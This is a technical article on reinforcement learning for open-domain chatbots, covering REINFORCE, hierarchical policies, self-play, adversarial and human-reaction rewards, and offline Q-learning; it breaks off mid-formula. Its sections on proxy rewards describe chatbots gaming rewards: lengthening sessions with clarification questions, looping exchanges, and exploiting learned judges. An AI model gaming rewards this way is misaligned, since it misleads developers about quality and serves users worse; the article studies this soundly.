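# Reinforcement learning for open-domain dialogue: hierarchical policies and the problem of optimising conversational rewards

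## Conversation as a reinforcement learning problem

Open-domain dialogue is conversation on any subject, with no fixed task whose completion a program could check. Systems built for it are often called social chatbots, while task-oriented systems help people do things such as book a flight or reserve a table. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought more reward. The reward for a booking system is easy to define because the customer either has the right ticket at the end or does not. A chat about a film or a bad day at work has no such end state, so developers who train a chatbot this way must choose a measurable quantity to stand in for good conversation.

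That choice can even reverse the sign of the reward. *A Review of Dialogue Systems* (Patlan, Tripathi and Korde, 2021) points out that designers of a form-filling system subtract reward for every extra question, while designers of a conversational system add reward for longer exchanges. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) similarly contrasts a booking agent, which should succeed in as few turns as possible, with a social chatbot, which earns its reward from user engagement. The survey measures engagement by the number of turns in a session.

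### Why imitation produced dull replies

The standard way to build a neural chatbot in the mid-2010s was to train it to imitate recorded conversations. Researchers collected millions of message-and-reply pairs and adjusted a network's weights to make each recorded reply more probable given its message (maximum likelihood training). The chatbots' replies were fluent but boring. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a network on 20 million pairs of film subtitles and listed its highest-scoring replies. For "How old are you?" the top reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 (closer to zero means more probable), compared with −1.64 for "Twenty-five".

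The phrase "I don't know" occurred in 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitle data, a high rate for such a varied collection. It also fits after almost any question, while informative answers split the remaining probability among many alternatives. Suppose that of 100 people asked their age, five say they don't know and the other 95 give ages spread evenly over sixty numbers. Each age then gets less than 2% of the probability, while "I don't know" gets 5%. A network that has learned these frequencies perfectly will still say "I don't know" if it is set to output the most probable reply. Beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial sentences as the network writes, also favours evasive replies, according to *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021).

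Li and colleagues left the training alone and changed how the system picked its reply. Instead of the reply $T$ with the highest $\log p(T\mid S)$ for a message $S$, they looked for the highest value of

$$\log p(T\mid S) - \lambda \log p(T),$$

which penalises replies that are common whatever the message. On Twitter conversations, a variant of this rule raised the number of distinct word pairs, divided by all words generated, from 0.107 to 0.270. The rule still scores one reply to one message, though, and has no term for what the other person will say next. Five years later Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, could still print a sample in which a likelihood-trained model answered "hello!" with "i don't know".

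This earlier work concerns networks far smaller than current ones. Since 2022, developers of large language models have commonly followed imitation with reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) traces this development. The reason for adding this second stage was already visible in the subtitle models, because imitation rewards a reply for being likely, regardless of how it affects the rest of the conversation.

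### States, actions and returns

Researchers treated dialogue as a sequence of decisions before neural chatbots existed. *Recent advances in conversational NLP* (2019) dates the idea to work by Levin and colleagues in 1998, who used a Markov decision process, the usual formal model in reinforcement learning. For a chatbot, the parts of this process are as follows.

- The state $s_t$ is the conversation up to step $t$.
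- The action $a_t$ is what the chatbot produces next.
- The policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a given state. Here it is a neural network with weights $\theta$.
- The reward $r_{t+1}$ is a number that arrives after the action, for instance +1 if the person laughs.
- The transition is whatever moves the conversation to its next state, above all the other person's answer.

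The learner tries to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If the rewards following a remark are 0, 0 and then 1 for a laugh, its return is 0.81 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.25 with $\gamma = 0.5$. A low $\gamma$ therefore favours remarks that are rewarded soon, while a high $\gamma$ gives more weight to later rewards, such as the reward for a story that a question eventually draws out.

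A chatbot observes only part of the true state of a conversation, because the transcript does not contain the person's mood or reasons for talking. Researchers model such cases as partially observable Markov decision processes, but work on chatbots often simplifies the problem by treating the transcript as the whole state.

### The REINFORCE update

The simplest way to improve a policy from sampled conversations is REINFORCE, a family of algorithms that Williams (1992) introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. For a single decision, the expected return is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,R(a)$. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \ln \pi$, its gradient is

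$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

This is an average over actions drawn from the policy itself, so one sampled action gives an unbiased, if noisy, estimate of it. The update for each step of a conversation is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, R_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

with $\eta$ a small learning rate. In words: take the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, and move along it in proportion to the return that followed.

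For example, a policy might choose among three replies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, computed by a softmax over one adjustable score per reply. If it samples the least likely reply and receives a return of 2, one policy-gradient update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises that reply's probability from 0.20 to about 0.24 and lowers the other two. If the return were −2, the update would make the reply less likely.

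The formula contains no derivative of the reward, so the reward can be anything a program can compute or a person can supply, such as a count of question marks or a star rating. This freedom is much of the method's appeal for dialogue. The update also resembles maximum likelihood training, which imitates human transcripts. The gradient is the same, but REINFORCE takes replies from the chatbot's own output instead of the transcripts and weights them by return instead of by a fixed 1.

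Learning from sampled conversations is noisy. If every chat ends with some positive reward, each update pushes up the probability of every sampled reply, good or bad, and only the size of the push distinguishes them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual remedy, which is to subtract a baseline from the return, such as the average return over the sampled conversations. Replies that did worse than average then become less probable.

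### Words or whole utterances

So far, "action" could mean a single word or a complete message, and the choice greatly changes the problem. The table compares the two for a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the size Saleh and colleagues used, and a chat in which the bot sends ten 30-word replies.

| | The action is a word | The action is an utterance |
|---|---|---|
| State | Conversation so far, plus the words already written in this reply | Conversation so far |
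| Possible actions per decision | 20,000 | About $10^{129}$ |
| Decisions in the chat | 300 | 10 |
| What follows an action | Usually the bot's next word | The person's answer |

A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows $20{,}000^{30}$ possible strings of 30 words, nearly all of them gibberish. Even 20,000 actions is a lot for reinforcement learning. Saleh and colleagues compare it with Atari video games, a common test in the field, which offer only tens of actions.

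Calling the utterance the action does not by itself change what the network learns. The probability of an utterance $u$ is the product of the probabilities of its words $y_1,\dots,y_n$, so

$$\ln \pi_\theta(u\mid s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \pi_\theta(y_i\mid s, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

Multiplying both sides by the same return and taking the gradient shows that the utterance-level update is identical to a word-level update that gives every word that return. The two approaches differ in how they measure time steps and in where the decision is made in the network. For example, a reward that arrives three replies, or 90 words, later keeps 97% of its value with $\gamma = 0.99$ per utterance, but only about 40% with $\gamma = 0.99$ per word.

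No network can list $10^{129}$ utterances and score each one, so utterance-level methods need a more compact action space. They may choose from a short list of ready-made candidates, or they may choose a latent variable, an internal vector that the model samples first and then uses to write the words. Saleh and colleagues' method, VHRL, uses a latent variable.

### Which words earned the reward?

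Credit assignment means working out which earlier words or utterances led to a later reward. Suppose a chatbot writes "Lisbon sounds lovely. Have you ever lived abroad?" and the person mentions a year in Chile. The bot answers "Oh nice, nice." The person carries on anyway, the bot asks "What was the food like?", and the person replies, delighted, that nobody has asked about this in years. A program that detects positive sentiment then gives a reward of +1.

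Without discounting, REINFORCE gives all sixteen of the bot's words the same weight, including both uses of "nice", although most readers would credit the question about living abroad and perhaps the one about food. This error averages out over many conversations, because chats with an empty "nice, nice" in the middle should go badly about as often as they go well, and with a baseline the resulting updates roughly cancel. The averaging requires a large number of conversations because there are thousands of possible words at each step and rewards come late.

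The difficulty persists beyond the small chatbots. REINFORCE and several newer algorithms give every token (a word or piece of a word) in an episode the same credit, which Zhang calls a crude approximation that works for shorter sequences. For models that act over many turns, Zhang divides the problem into two layers, first which turn mattered and then which tokens within it. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) makes the same division for agents that carry out tasks such as web navigation. It adds that an action's influence grows with its length under a common way of averaging the training loss over all tokens. A forty-token reply would then affect training much more than a ten-token reply with the same credit.

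More data does not always help either. Zhang proves that a record of text, actions and rewards may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt. For example, suppose telephone operators joke only with callers who sound cheerful, and every caller gives top marks. The transcripts show top marks after both jokes and plain answers, but they omit the tone of voice. The same transcripts could arise whether jokes are harmful or beneficial on average. A chatbot that learns from them cannot find out which is true without trying jokes on both cheerful and other callers.

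### Managers and workers

Hierarchical reinforcement learning attacks delayed credit by splitting the policy into levels, with the higher level acting less often and guiding the lower. Its most widely used formal version is the options framework of Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option is a course of action that lasts for several steps. In the definition that Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) give in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, it has three components: a policy that selects actions while the option runs, a condition on the states in which it may start, and a function that gives the probability of its ending in each state. A high-level policy picks an option, waits until it ends, and picks again. If an option runs for $\tau$ steps, the high level treats the whole stretch as one action, whose reward is the average, over the ways the option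 may play out, of

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\tau-1}\, r_{t+\tau}.$$

Hundreds of small steps can shrink in this way to a handful of decisions.

In a conversation, an option can be as large as a skill or as small as a single utterance. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) treat the skills of Microsoft's social chatbot as options. In one sample conversation, XiaoIce begins with general chat, moves to a music skill at turn 4, recommends a song at turn 15 and helps with a concert ticket at turn 18. A single utterance also fits the definition of an option because it may start whenever the bot's turn comes, a word-level policy carries it out, and it ends at the end-of-message marker.

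The other common approach uses a manager and a worker. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017), the manager slowly issues goals, which are directions in a learned internal space, and the worker picks every action. The manager learns only from the environment's reward, while the worker also receives an internal reward for moving in the direction of the goal. This separate reward for the lower level is the main difference from options, as *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) explains. Saleh and colleagues consider it a weakness because a worker that optimises only for its sub-goal may do poorly on the real reward. In dialogue, the manager policy makes decisions about the whole utterance, and the worker policy picks the words.

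A hierarchy cannot raise the best achievable return. Klissarov and colleagues note that single actions are always enough to express an optimal policy, so any gain comes from faster learning, and a division that suits the problem badly can slow learning down. Vezhnevets and colleagues report that, in earlier work, systems that learned their options and high-level policy together tended to end up with either one option that did everything or a high level that switched options at every step. The end of each message is a ready-made place to divide a conversation, but what the manager should decide before the worker starts writing is much less obvious.

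### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Dividing decisions between the levels of a hierarchical policy does not fix a bad reward. A proxy reward is a measurable quantity that designers use in training in place of the quality they want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without improving that quality, or while making it worse.

Zhou and colleagues, who designed XiaoIce, judged the chatbot by the average number of conversation turns per session, on the view that people who enjoy a chat keep it going. But a bot can also lengthen a session by replying "I don't understand, what do you mean?", since the person then has to explain. They cite studies in which bland replies like this sometimes increased the number of turns, and argue that few people would come back to such a bot. They therefore averaged the measure over one to six months of use. This makes bland replies less effective at raising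 the score, though the measure still doesn't capture the value of what anyone said.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the expected returns of a policy under the two rewards. The pair is hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

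If $\pi$ holds pleasant ten-turn chats and $\pi'$ holds tedious fourteen-turn chats full of clarification, turn count and enjoyment form a hackable pair. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost any proxy for good conversation is therefore hackable in principle. The theorem does not show that training will find the bad policy, which is why they call their definition conservative.

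*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more testable definition, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. For a chatbot, the starting policy is usually the imitation-trained model, and a KL penalty (a cost for changing the model's word probabilities) keeps the new policy close to it. The comparison still requires some measure of the true reward, and in open-domain dialogue the closest available measure is the judgement of people who have talked to both versions.

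## Hand-written rewards and simulated conversations, 2016–2018

Reinforcement learning needs many conversations, and having people judge them is slow and expensive. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, avoided human judging by writing the reward as a formula and letting the chatbot talk to a copy of itself (self-play). Later researchers met many of the problems of this period again with much larger models.

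### Two copies of one chatbot

Li and colleagues started with a network trained to imitate about 80 million message-and-reply pairs from film subtitles. Its state was the last two utterances, $p_i$ by one speaker and $q_i$ by the other, and its action $a$ was the whole next utterance. Before self-play, they trained the network to produce replies with high mutual information, so that two copies would not start by saying "i don't know" to each other. The same idea was behind their 2015 remedy for dull replies. Each simulated conversation opened with a subtitle line to which the imitation-trained network was unlikely to give a dull reply.

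Three formulas scored every utterance. The first measures ease of answering:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\frac{\log p_{\text{seq2seq}}(d_k\mid a)}{N_{d_k}}.$$

Here $d_1,\dots,d_8$ are the dull replies on a hand-written list, such as "I have no idea", $N_{d_k}$ is the number of tokens in reply $d_k$, and $p_{\text{seq2seq}}$ is the probability under the original imitation-trained network. If the dull replies have an average log-probability of −4 per token after one utterance and −2 after another, the first utterance gets a reward of 4 and the second gets 2. Because the imitation-trained network stands in for the listener, $r_1$ measures how easily that network can answer, which may differ from how easily a person can.

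The second formula, for information flow, penalises a speaker for repeating itself:

$$r_2 = -\log\cos(h_{p_i}, h_{p_{i+1}}).$$

The vectors $h$ are the network's internal representations of two consecutive utterances by the same speaker. A cosine of 0.9 between them (nearly the same meaning) gives a reward of 0.11, while a cosine of 0.3 gives 1.20.

A string of unrelated words could score well on both formulas. The third, for semantic coherence, is meant to prevent this:

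$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log p_{\text{seq2seq}}(a\mid q_i,p_i) + \frac{1}{N_{q_i}}\log p^{\text{backward}}_{\text{seq2seq}}(q_i\mid a).$$

The first term is high when the reply is likely given the conversation. The second uses a backward network, which predicts the previous message from the reply. An all-purpose reply such as "I don't know" scores badly on the second term because it contains little information about the previous message. The first term also keeps the policy close to the original model, much as a KL penalty does, but it lacks the part of that penalty that rewards variety.

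The total reward was $0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$. Li and colleagues used REINFORCE to maximise its sum over the simulated conversation. They started with conversations of two turns and gradually lengthened them to five. They stopped there because, with five candidate replies at each turn, one opening line already allowed 3,125 different conversations. Their update multiplied the gradient for every utterance by the reward of the whole conversation, so a good fourth utterance also increased the reward assigned to a poor third one.

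### Longer conversations and what ended them

Over 1,000 opening messages, the trained model's simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, against 3.40 for the mutual-information model and 2.68 for the plain imitation-trained model. Li and colleagues counted a conversation as over when a speaker produced one of eight dull phrases, or when two consecutive utterances by the same speaker shared more than 80% of their words. The reward included a corresponding penalty for each condition, with $r_1$ penalising eight dull replies and $r_2$ penalising similar consecutive utterances. The longer conversations are therefore weaker evidence than they look, because they mainly confirm that training raised the quantity it was designed to raise.

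The model could also produce loops that met neither stopping condition. In one simulated conversation, a speaker asks "What's your name?", the other answers "Daniel", and the first asks "How old are you?" The reply is "Twelve. What's your name?", to which the first speaker also answers "Daniel", and the exchange repeats with the roles swapped. Because three utterances rotate between two speakers, neither speaker says the same thing twice in a row, so $r_2$ does not detect the repetition. The network could not detect it either, because its input contained only the last two utterances. Under the stopping rules, such a conversation would run to the limit of just under eight turns and count among the most successful.

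Crowdworkers provided more independent evidence, with three judging each item. They preferred the trained model's simulated conversations in 72% of comparisons and the mutual-information model's in 12%. For single replies the two models were nearly even, at 40% and 36%. When asked which reply would be easier to answer, the crowdworkers chose the trained model's in 52% of comparisons and the other model's in 23%. The trained model often ended its replies with a question, which probably explains much of this advantage. Asked "How old are you?", it answered "I'm 16, why are you asking?", while the mutual-information model answered only "I'm 16."

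The 72% also needs careful interpretation because the judges only read transcripts of five-turn conversations and never talked to the chatbot. The mutual-information model's conversations broke down after 3.4 turns on average, and in one, two speakers said "See you later" to each other indefinitely. Avoiding such a collapse may have been enough to win many comparisons.

Li and colleagues called the reward the fundamental problem. They wrote that a hand-written formula "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation" and that real rewards from people would be better. In his dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), Jiwei Li adds that human rewards are costly and hard to scale up, so the group next trained a machine to judge instead.

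### A reward learned by telling people from machines

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, replaced the three formulas with a second network, the discriminator. It reads a conversation history $x$ and a reply $y$ and estimates the probability $Q_+(x,y)$ that a human wrote the reply. The chatbot, called the generator, learns to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[Q_+(x,y)\big].$$

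Training alternates between the two networks, with five discriminator updates for each generator update. In principle, this makes the reward harder to exploit than a fixed formula. If the chatbot starts ending every reply with a question, the discriminator can learn that such endings are a sign of a machine, and replies that use them then receive a lower reward.

REINFORCE gives every word of a reply the same reward. If a person answers "what's your name" with "I am John" and the chatbot answers "I don't know", the chatbot's "I" should not be penalised, because the person's answer starts the same way. Li and colleagues therefore estimated a reward after every word by having the generator complete each partial reply five times and averaging the discriminator's scores. A 20-word reply needs 100 completions, so they had to spread the work over eight graphics processors.

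Training was also unstable, and after a few hours the generator's ability to predict human replies collapsed. When the generator starts producing bad replies, the discriminator identifies them all as machine-generated and gives them low scores. The generator almost never samples a good reply by chance, so it has no high-scoring replies to learn from. Li and colleagues fixed this by alternating the adversarial updates with ordinary training to imitate human replies.

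In the human evaluation, the adversarial model beat the mutual-information model in 62% of single-reply comparisons and lost in 18%. In three-turn simulated conversations, it won 72% and lost 10%. The improvement in single replies is the main advance on the 2016 rewards, but this comparison is indirect because each paper tested its own model against the mutual-information system on different samples.

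A separately trained evaluator confused the adversarially trained chatbot's replies with human ones in only 9.8% of cases, where 50% would mean that the two were indistinguishable. Sampling words at random from the imitation-trained model's probabilities scored 37.2%, but many of these replies were incoherent or irrelevant. The evaluator could tell them from randomly chosen human replies with only 67.9% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the adversarial model's replies. Fooling a classifier is therefore also only a proxy for good conversation, since randomness can raise the score without making the replies better.

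Adversarial training soon lost support as a way to generate text. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) compared several adversarially trained systems with models trained only to imitate text, using synthetic data and long texts but not dialogue. The imitation models gave a better combination of quality and diversity once the researchers adjusted the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable words.

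This reward has returned since 2025, with large language models as judges. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to imitate the human side of a chat. A judge compared each generated message with the real person's and gave a score $s$ from 1 (the real message is clearly the human one) to 7 (the generated message is), and the reward was $(\min\{s,5\}-1)/6$. They capped the score at 5 because early versions had learned to look more human to the judge than people did. In a test with human readers, the trained model's chat messages passed for the real person's 57% of the time, against 49% before reinforcement learning. On Reddit discussions it reached 50%, no better than a model trained to match the content of the real comment.

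Other recent attempts went worse. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that models trained on a language-model judge's scores learned to exploit the judge, assigned much lower probability to real human replies, and won no comparisons in a blind test. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a human-or-machine reward model for a companion chatbot. When the reward model was given replies without the preceding conversation, it learned only surface style, and the chatbot wrote human-sounding replies that did not fit what the user had said. To address this, they added examples in which a fluent reply follows the wrong message.

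### MILABOT: choosing among ready-made replies

Another response to the difficulty of open-domain dialogue was to limit what the policy could do. In September 2016, Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams to build chatbots for users of its Alexa voice assistant. *Conversational AI* (2018) gives the long-term goal as a 20-minute conversation. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, the University of Montreal's entry. It had 22 response models, from fixed templates to neural networks. Each could propose a reply, and the policy only had to choose one. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, the candidates included a fact about the names for male and female rabbits, a question about love at first sight, and "bye doggie".

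Serban and colleagues rejected self-play for this system because people speak differently to a chatbot than to other people and expect different answers, which makes a copy of the chatbot a poor stand-in for a user. They used two kinds of human judgement instead.

- Crowdworkers rated candidate replies for appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 199,678 labels. The workers tended to overrate generic replies that would become tiresome over a whole conversation, so the researchers lowered many of those labels by hand.
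- Alexa users could rate the whole conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. These scores are closer to the real goal but much noisier, and only a few thousand were available. A model trained to predict them reached a rank correlation of just 0.19 with the actual scores.

One policy learned from the user scores with a version of REINFORCE for recorded conversations. If a conversation of $T$ turns received a score of $R$, each reply earned $R/T$, except that a reply followed by a negative comment from the user earned zero. (Later researchers made such reactions the main reward.) The update was

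$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)}\; r_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the conversation so far and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that held the recorded conversation. The ratio gives more weight to choices that the new policy makes more often than the old one did. An exact correction would multiply the ratios for all earlier turns as well, but the product varies so wildly that the researchers kept only the current one and accepted some bias.

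Another policy was trained in a simulation. The simulation predicted only three features of the user's next message: which of ten types it belonged to (such as a request or a greeting), its sentiment, and whether it was generic. Predicting the exact words would have been about as hard as the chatbot's own task. The simulation then drew a recorded conversation whose last message had those features, and the policy chose a reply. A network trained on the crowd labels supplied a reward between −2 and 2. The policy used Q-learning to estimate the return of each candidate reply and chose the one with the highest estimate. Its discount factor was at most 0.5, so a reward three turns away counted for at most an eighth of its value.

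In the first live test, from 29 July to 6 August 2017, Alexa users were randomly assigned to one of six policies. Each policy received about two hundred scores. Conversation lengths include utterances from both the user and the system.

| Policy | What it learned from | User score (95% interval) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Nothing | 2.86 ± 0.22 | 31.8 |
| Supervised | Crowd labels | 2.80 ± 0.21 | 34.9 |
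| Supervised, learned reward | Crowd labels, then predicted user scores | 2.74 ± 0.21 | 27.8 |
| REINFORCE | Crowd labels, then user scores | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 37.5 |
| REINFORCE, learned reward | Crowd labels, then predicted user scores | 2.84 ± 0.23 | 34.6 |
| Q-learning | Crowd labels, then simulation | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 30.3 |

In the first test, the Q-learning policy scored significantly higher than the others, and above the 2.92 average of all teams in the semi-finals. In the second test, REINFORCE scored 3.06 and Q-learning 2.92, and in the third, REINFORCE scored 3.03 and Q-learning 3.06. Neither difference was significant. Serban and colleagues suggest that the results may have changed because fewer children were using the system as the school holidays ended and because users had come to expect more, though they also allow that the tests may have been too small. Neither later test included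 the fixed rule or the supervised policy, so only the first test provides evidence that reinforcement learning beat these simpler methods, and in that test the REINFORCE policy only tied with the fixed rule.

The table also shows that the REINFORCE policy had the longest conversations but a user score 0.29 points below Q-learning's. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018) took the extra length as a sign of more engaging conversations, but the full report notes that some of the long conversations may have come from frustrated users repeating a question in the hope of a better answer. The REINFORCE policy strongly favoured safe, generic template replies, while the Q-learning policy more often chose riskier, specific ones, such as a search result or a reader's comment from the *Washington Post*.

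Choosing from a list keeps a policy from producing gibberish, but the policy cannot give a good reply that no response model has proposed. About 46% of the supervised policy's choices on the crowdworkers' test set were still "poor" or "very poor". Later systems still chose from a list but built it differently.

### Choosing what kind of thing to say

*Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts* (Xu, Wu and Wu, 2018) restricted the policy further, to a choice of seven dialogue acts, the kinds of move an utterance can make. Six of the acts make a statement, ask a question or give an answer, either on the current topic or on a new one. The seventh covers the rest, such as greetings. One network picks the act and another writes an utterance to match. Both first learned from 9 million conversations on a Chinese forum. Reinforcement learning then changed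 only the network that picks the act, called the manager in hierarchical reinforcement learning. Keeping the other network, the worker, fixed protected the fluency of the text.

The reward for an act $a_i$ in state $s_i$ was

$$r(a_i,s_i) = 0.67\,\mathbb{E}[\text{len}(a_i,s_i)] + 0.33\,\mathbb{E}[\text{rel}(a_i,s_i)].$$

Xu and colleagues estimated both averages by continuing the conversation ten times in self-play. The first is the conversation's length in turns, up to 20, and the second is the average relevance of its replies, as scored by a separate network. If relevance runs from 0 to 1, as is usual for such networks, one extra turn is worth twice as much as changing every reply from irrelevant to perfectly relevant.

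After reinforcement learning, the policy changed the subject more often. The share of simulated conversations with at least one topic switch rose from 65.4% to 94.4%, and average length rose from 7.36 to 7.87 turns. Five testers also held 100 conversations with each chatbot without knowing which one they were talking to, and stopped when they felt the conversation could not go on. In these conversations, reinforcement learning raised the average length from 5.24 to 5.58 turns. Xu and colleagues' reimplementation of the 2016 self-play method averaged 4.54 turns, so about two thirds of the improvement over that method was present before any reinforcement learning on dialogue acts.

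Conversations between people do tend to be longer when the topic switches. On the forum, they averaged 8.4 turns with a switch and 7 without, although a longer conversation also has more chances to contain one. Reinforcement learning lengthened the chatbot's conversations but also led to more bad replies. When three judges rated replies to fixed contexts, the share they found informative and interesting rose from 24.4% to 27.3% with reinforcement learning, while the share that was irrelevant, ungrammatical or made no sense rose from 27.9% to 34.1%.

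## Learning from people's reactions in chat, 2019–2020

People show how a conversation with a chatbot is going when they laugh, write more, sound happier or stop answering. MILABOT's designers gave no reward for a reply that drew a negative comment. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, made people's reactions the main part of the reward. They also penalised the chatbot for moving away from its original language model, a penalty that developers still commonly use when they train large language models. Their chatbots were recurrent networks with fewer than 100 million parameters, so the chatbots' ratings are weak evidence about current systems.

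### Seven rewards

Jaques and colleagues chose seven measurements, partly from psychological studies of listening and laughter, and added them up with nearly equal weights.

| Reward | How the program computed it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.5 for a question word in the bot's message, plus 0.5 for a question mark | 0.157 |
| Laughter | Number of times "ha" occurs in the person's reply | 0.153 |
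| Words elicited | Number of words in the person's reply | 0.148 |
| Sentiment | How positive the person's reply is | 0.142 |
| Improving sentiment | Whether the most positive moment came after the most negative one | 0.142 |
| Similarity | How close in meaning the bot's reply is to the person's message | 0.138 |
| Conversation length | $\gamma^{N-n}N$ for utterance $n$ in a conversation of $N$ | 0.120 |

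The sentiment score came from DeepMoji, a network trained on tweets to predict which of 64 emojis would go with a text. The researchers gave each emoji a weight, and the score was the weighted sum of the predictions. The formula for conversation length gives most credit to the last few utterances. With ten utterances and $\gamma = 0.5$, the ninth gets 5 and the eighth gets 2.5.

Five of the seven rewards, with about 70% of the total weight, depend on what the person does, but even these are rough measures. For instance, a literal count of "ha" also counts "what" and "that". The bot can earn the question reward by itself with any message that contains "where" and a question mark, and Jaques and colleagues warned that this reward would be easy to exploit. The bot can also partly control the similarity reward by echoing the person's words.

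### Why unseen replies look too good

Jaques and colleagues trained their bot with offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner has only a fixed set of recorded conversations. They did not let it learn while it talked to people, because a bot that changes during use may pick up behaviour that nobody has checked. They point to a Microsoft chatbot that the company removed in 2016 after it turned offensive within a day. Training offline also let them score the same conversations with a new reward whenever they thought of one.

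The dataset contained 14,232 exchanges, each a user's message and a bot's reply. They came from conversations with more than 40 models, which differed in architecture and were trained on film dialogue or Reddit. The new policy therefore had to learn from replies it would often not have produced.

The learning method was Q-learning, as in one of MILABOT's policies, but the network now estimated a return $Q(s,a)$ for each of 20,000 possible next words $a$, not for a short list of ready-made replies. (The same group's utterance-level method, VHRL, added a decision about the whole message.) Training moves each estimate towards the target

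$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_T(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $Q_T$ is a copy of the network that changes more slowly. In the middle of a message, the next state is simply the message with one more word. After the last word, the program adds the person's recorded answer and looks up the highest value among the possible first words of the bot's next message.

Taking the maximum of the network's estimates inflates the target. Suppose that all 20,000 words are really worth 0.5 and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates are correct on average, but the highest will be about 0.9. The target includes this value, so the estimate for the previous word rises too, and the error spreads back through the message.

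If the learner could hold new conversations, it would try the overvalued word, receive less reward than predicted and lower its estimate. An offline learner never gets this correction. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the underlying problem extrapolation error, in which the network assigns unrealistic values to actions missing from the data.

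They demonstrated the problem with a simulated hopping robot. In one test, two learners used the same algorithm and the same data, but only one of them controlled the robot while the data accumulated. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another test, the learner had a million recorded steps from an expert. It soon began to choose actions that the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates grew without limit. The problem is harder in chat because there are so many possible actions, and most combinations of words never occur in a record of 14,232 exchanges.

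### Lower estimates and a penalty

The first remedy was to lower the uncertain estimates. Dropout switches off a random part of the network on each run, so repeated runs give different estimates for the same word. Jaques and colleagues ran the network five times and kept the lowest estimate. If a word is common in the data, the estimates might range from 0.49 to 0.52, so taking the lowest changes little. If the word is rare, they might range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the learner would use 0.1.

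The second remedy changed what the policy was trying to maximise. If $q$ is the new policy's distribution over sequences of words and $p$ is the original language model's, the objective is

$$L(q) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r]}{c} - D_{\text{KL}}[q\,\|\,p].$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and a larger $c$ keeps the policy closer to the original model. For each word $a$ in state $s$, the objective adds up

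$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a\mid s) - \log \pi(a\mid s).$$

The term $\log p$ favours words to which the original model gives high probability, which the record is also more likely to cover. The term $-\log\pi$ favours variety. If the new policy doubles a word's probability, the two terms together add a penalty of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, each time it uses that word.

The third remedy, Ψ-learning, replaces the maximum in the target with a softer sum:

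$$\Psi^*(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a\mid s) + \gamma\log\sum_{a'}\exp\Psi^*(s',a').$$

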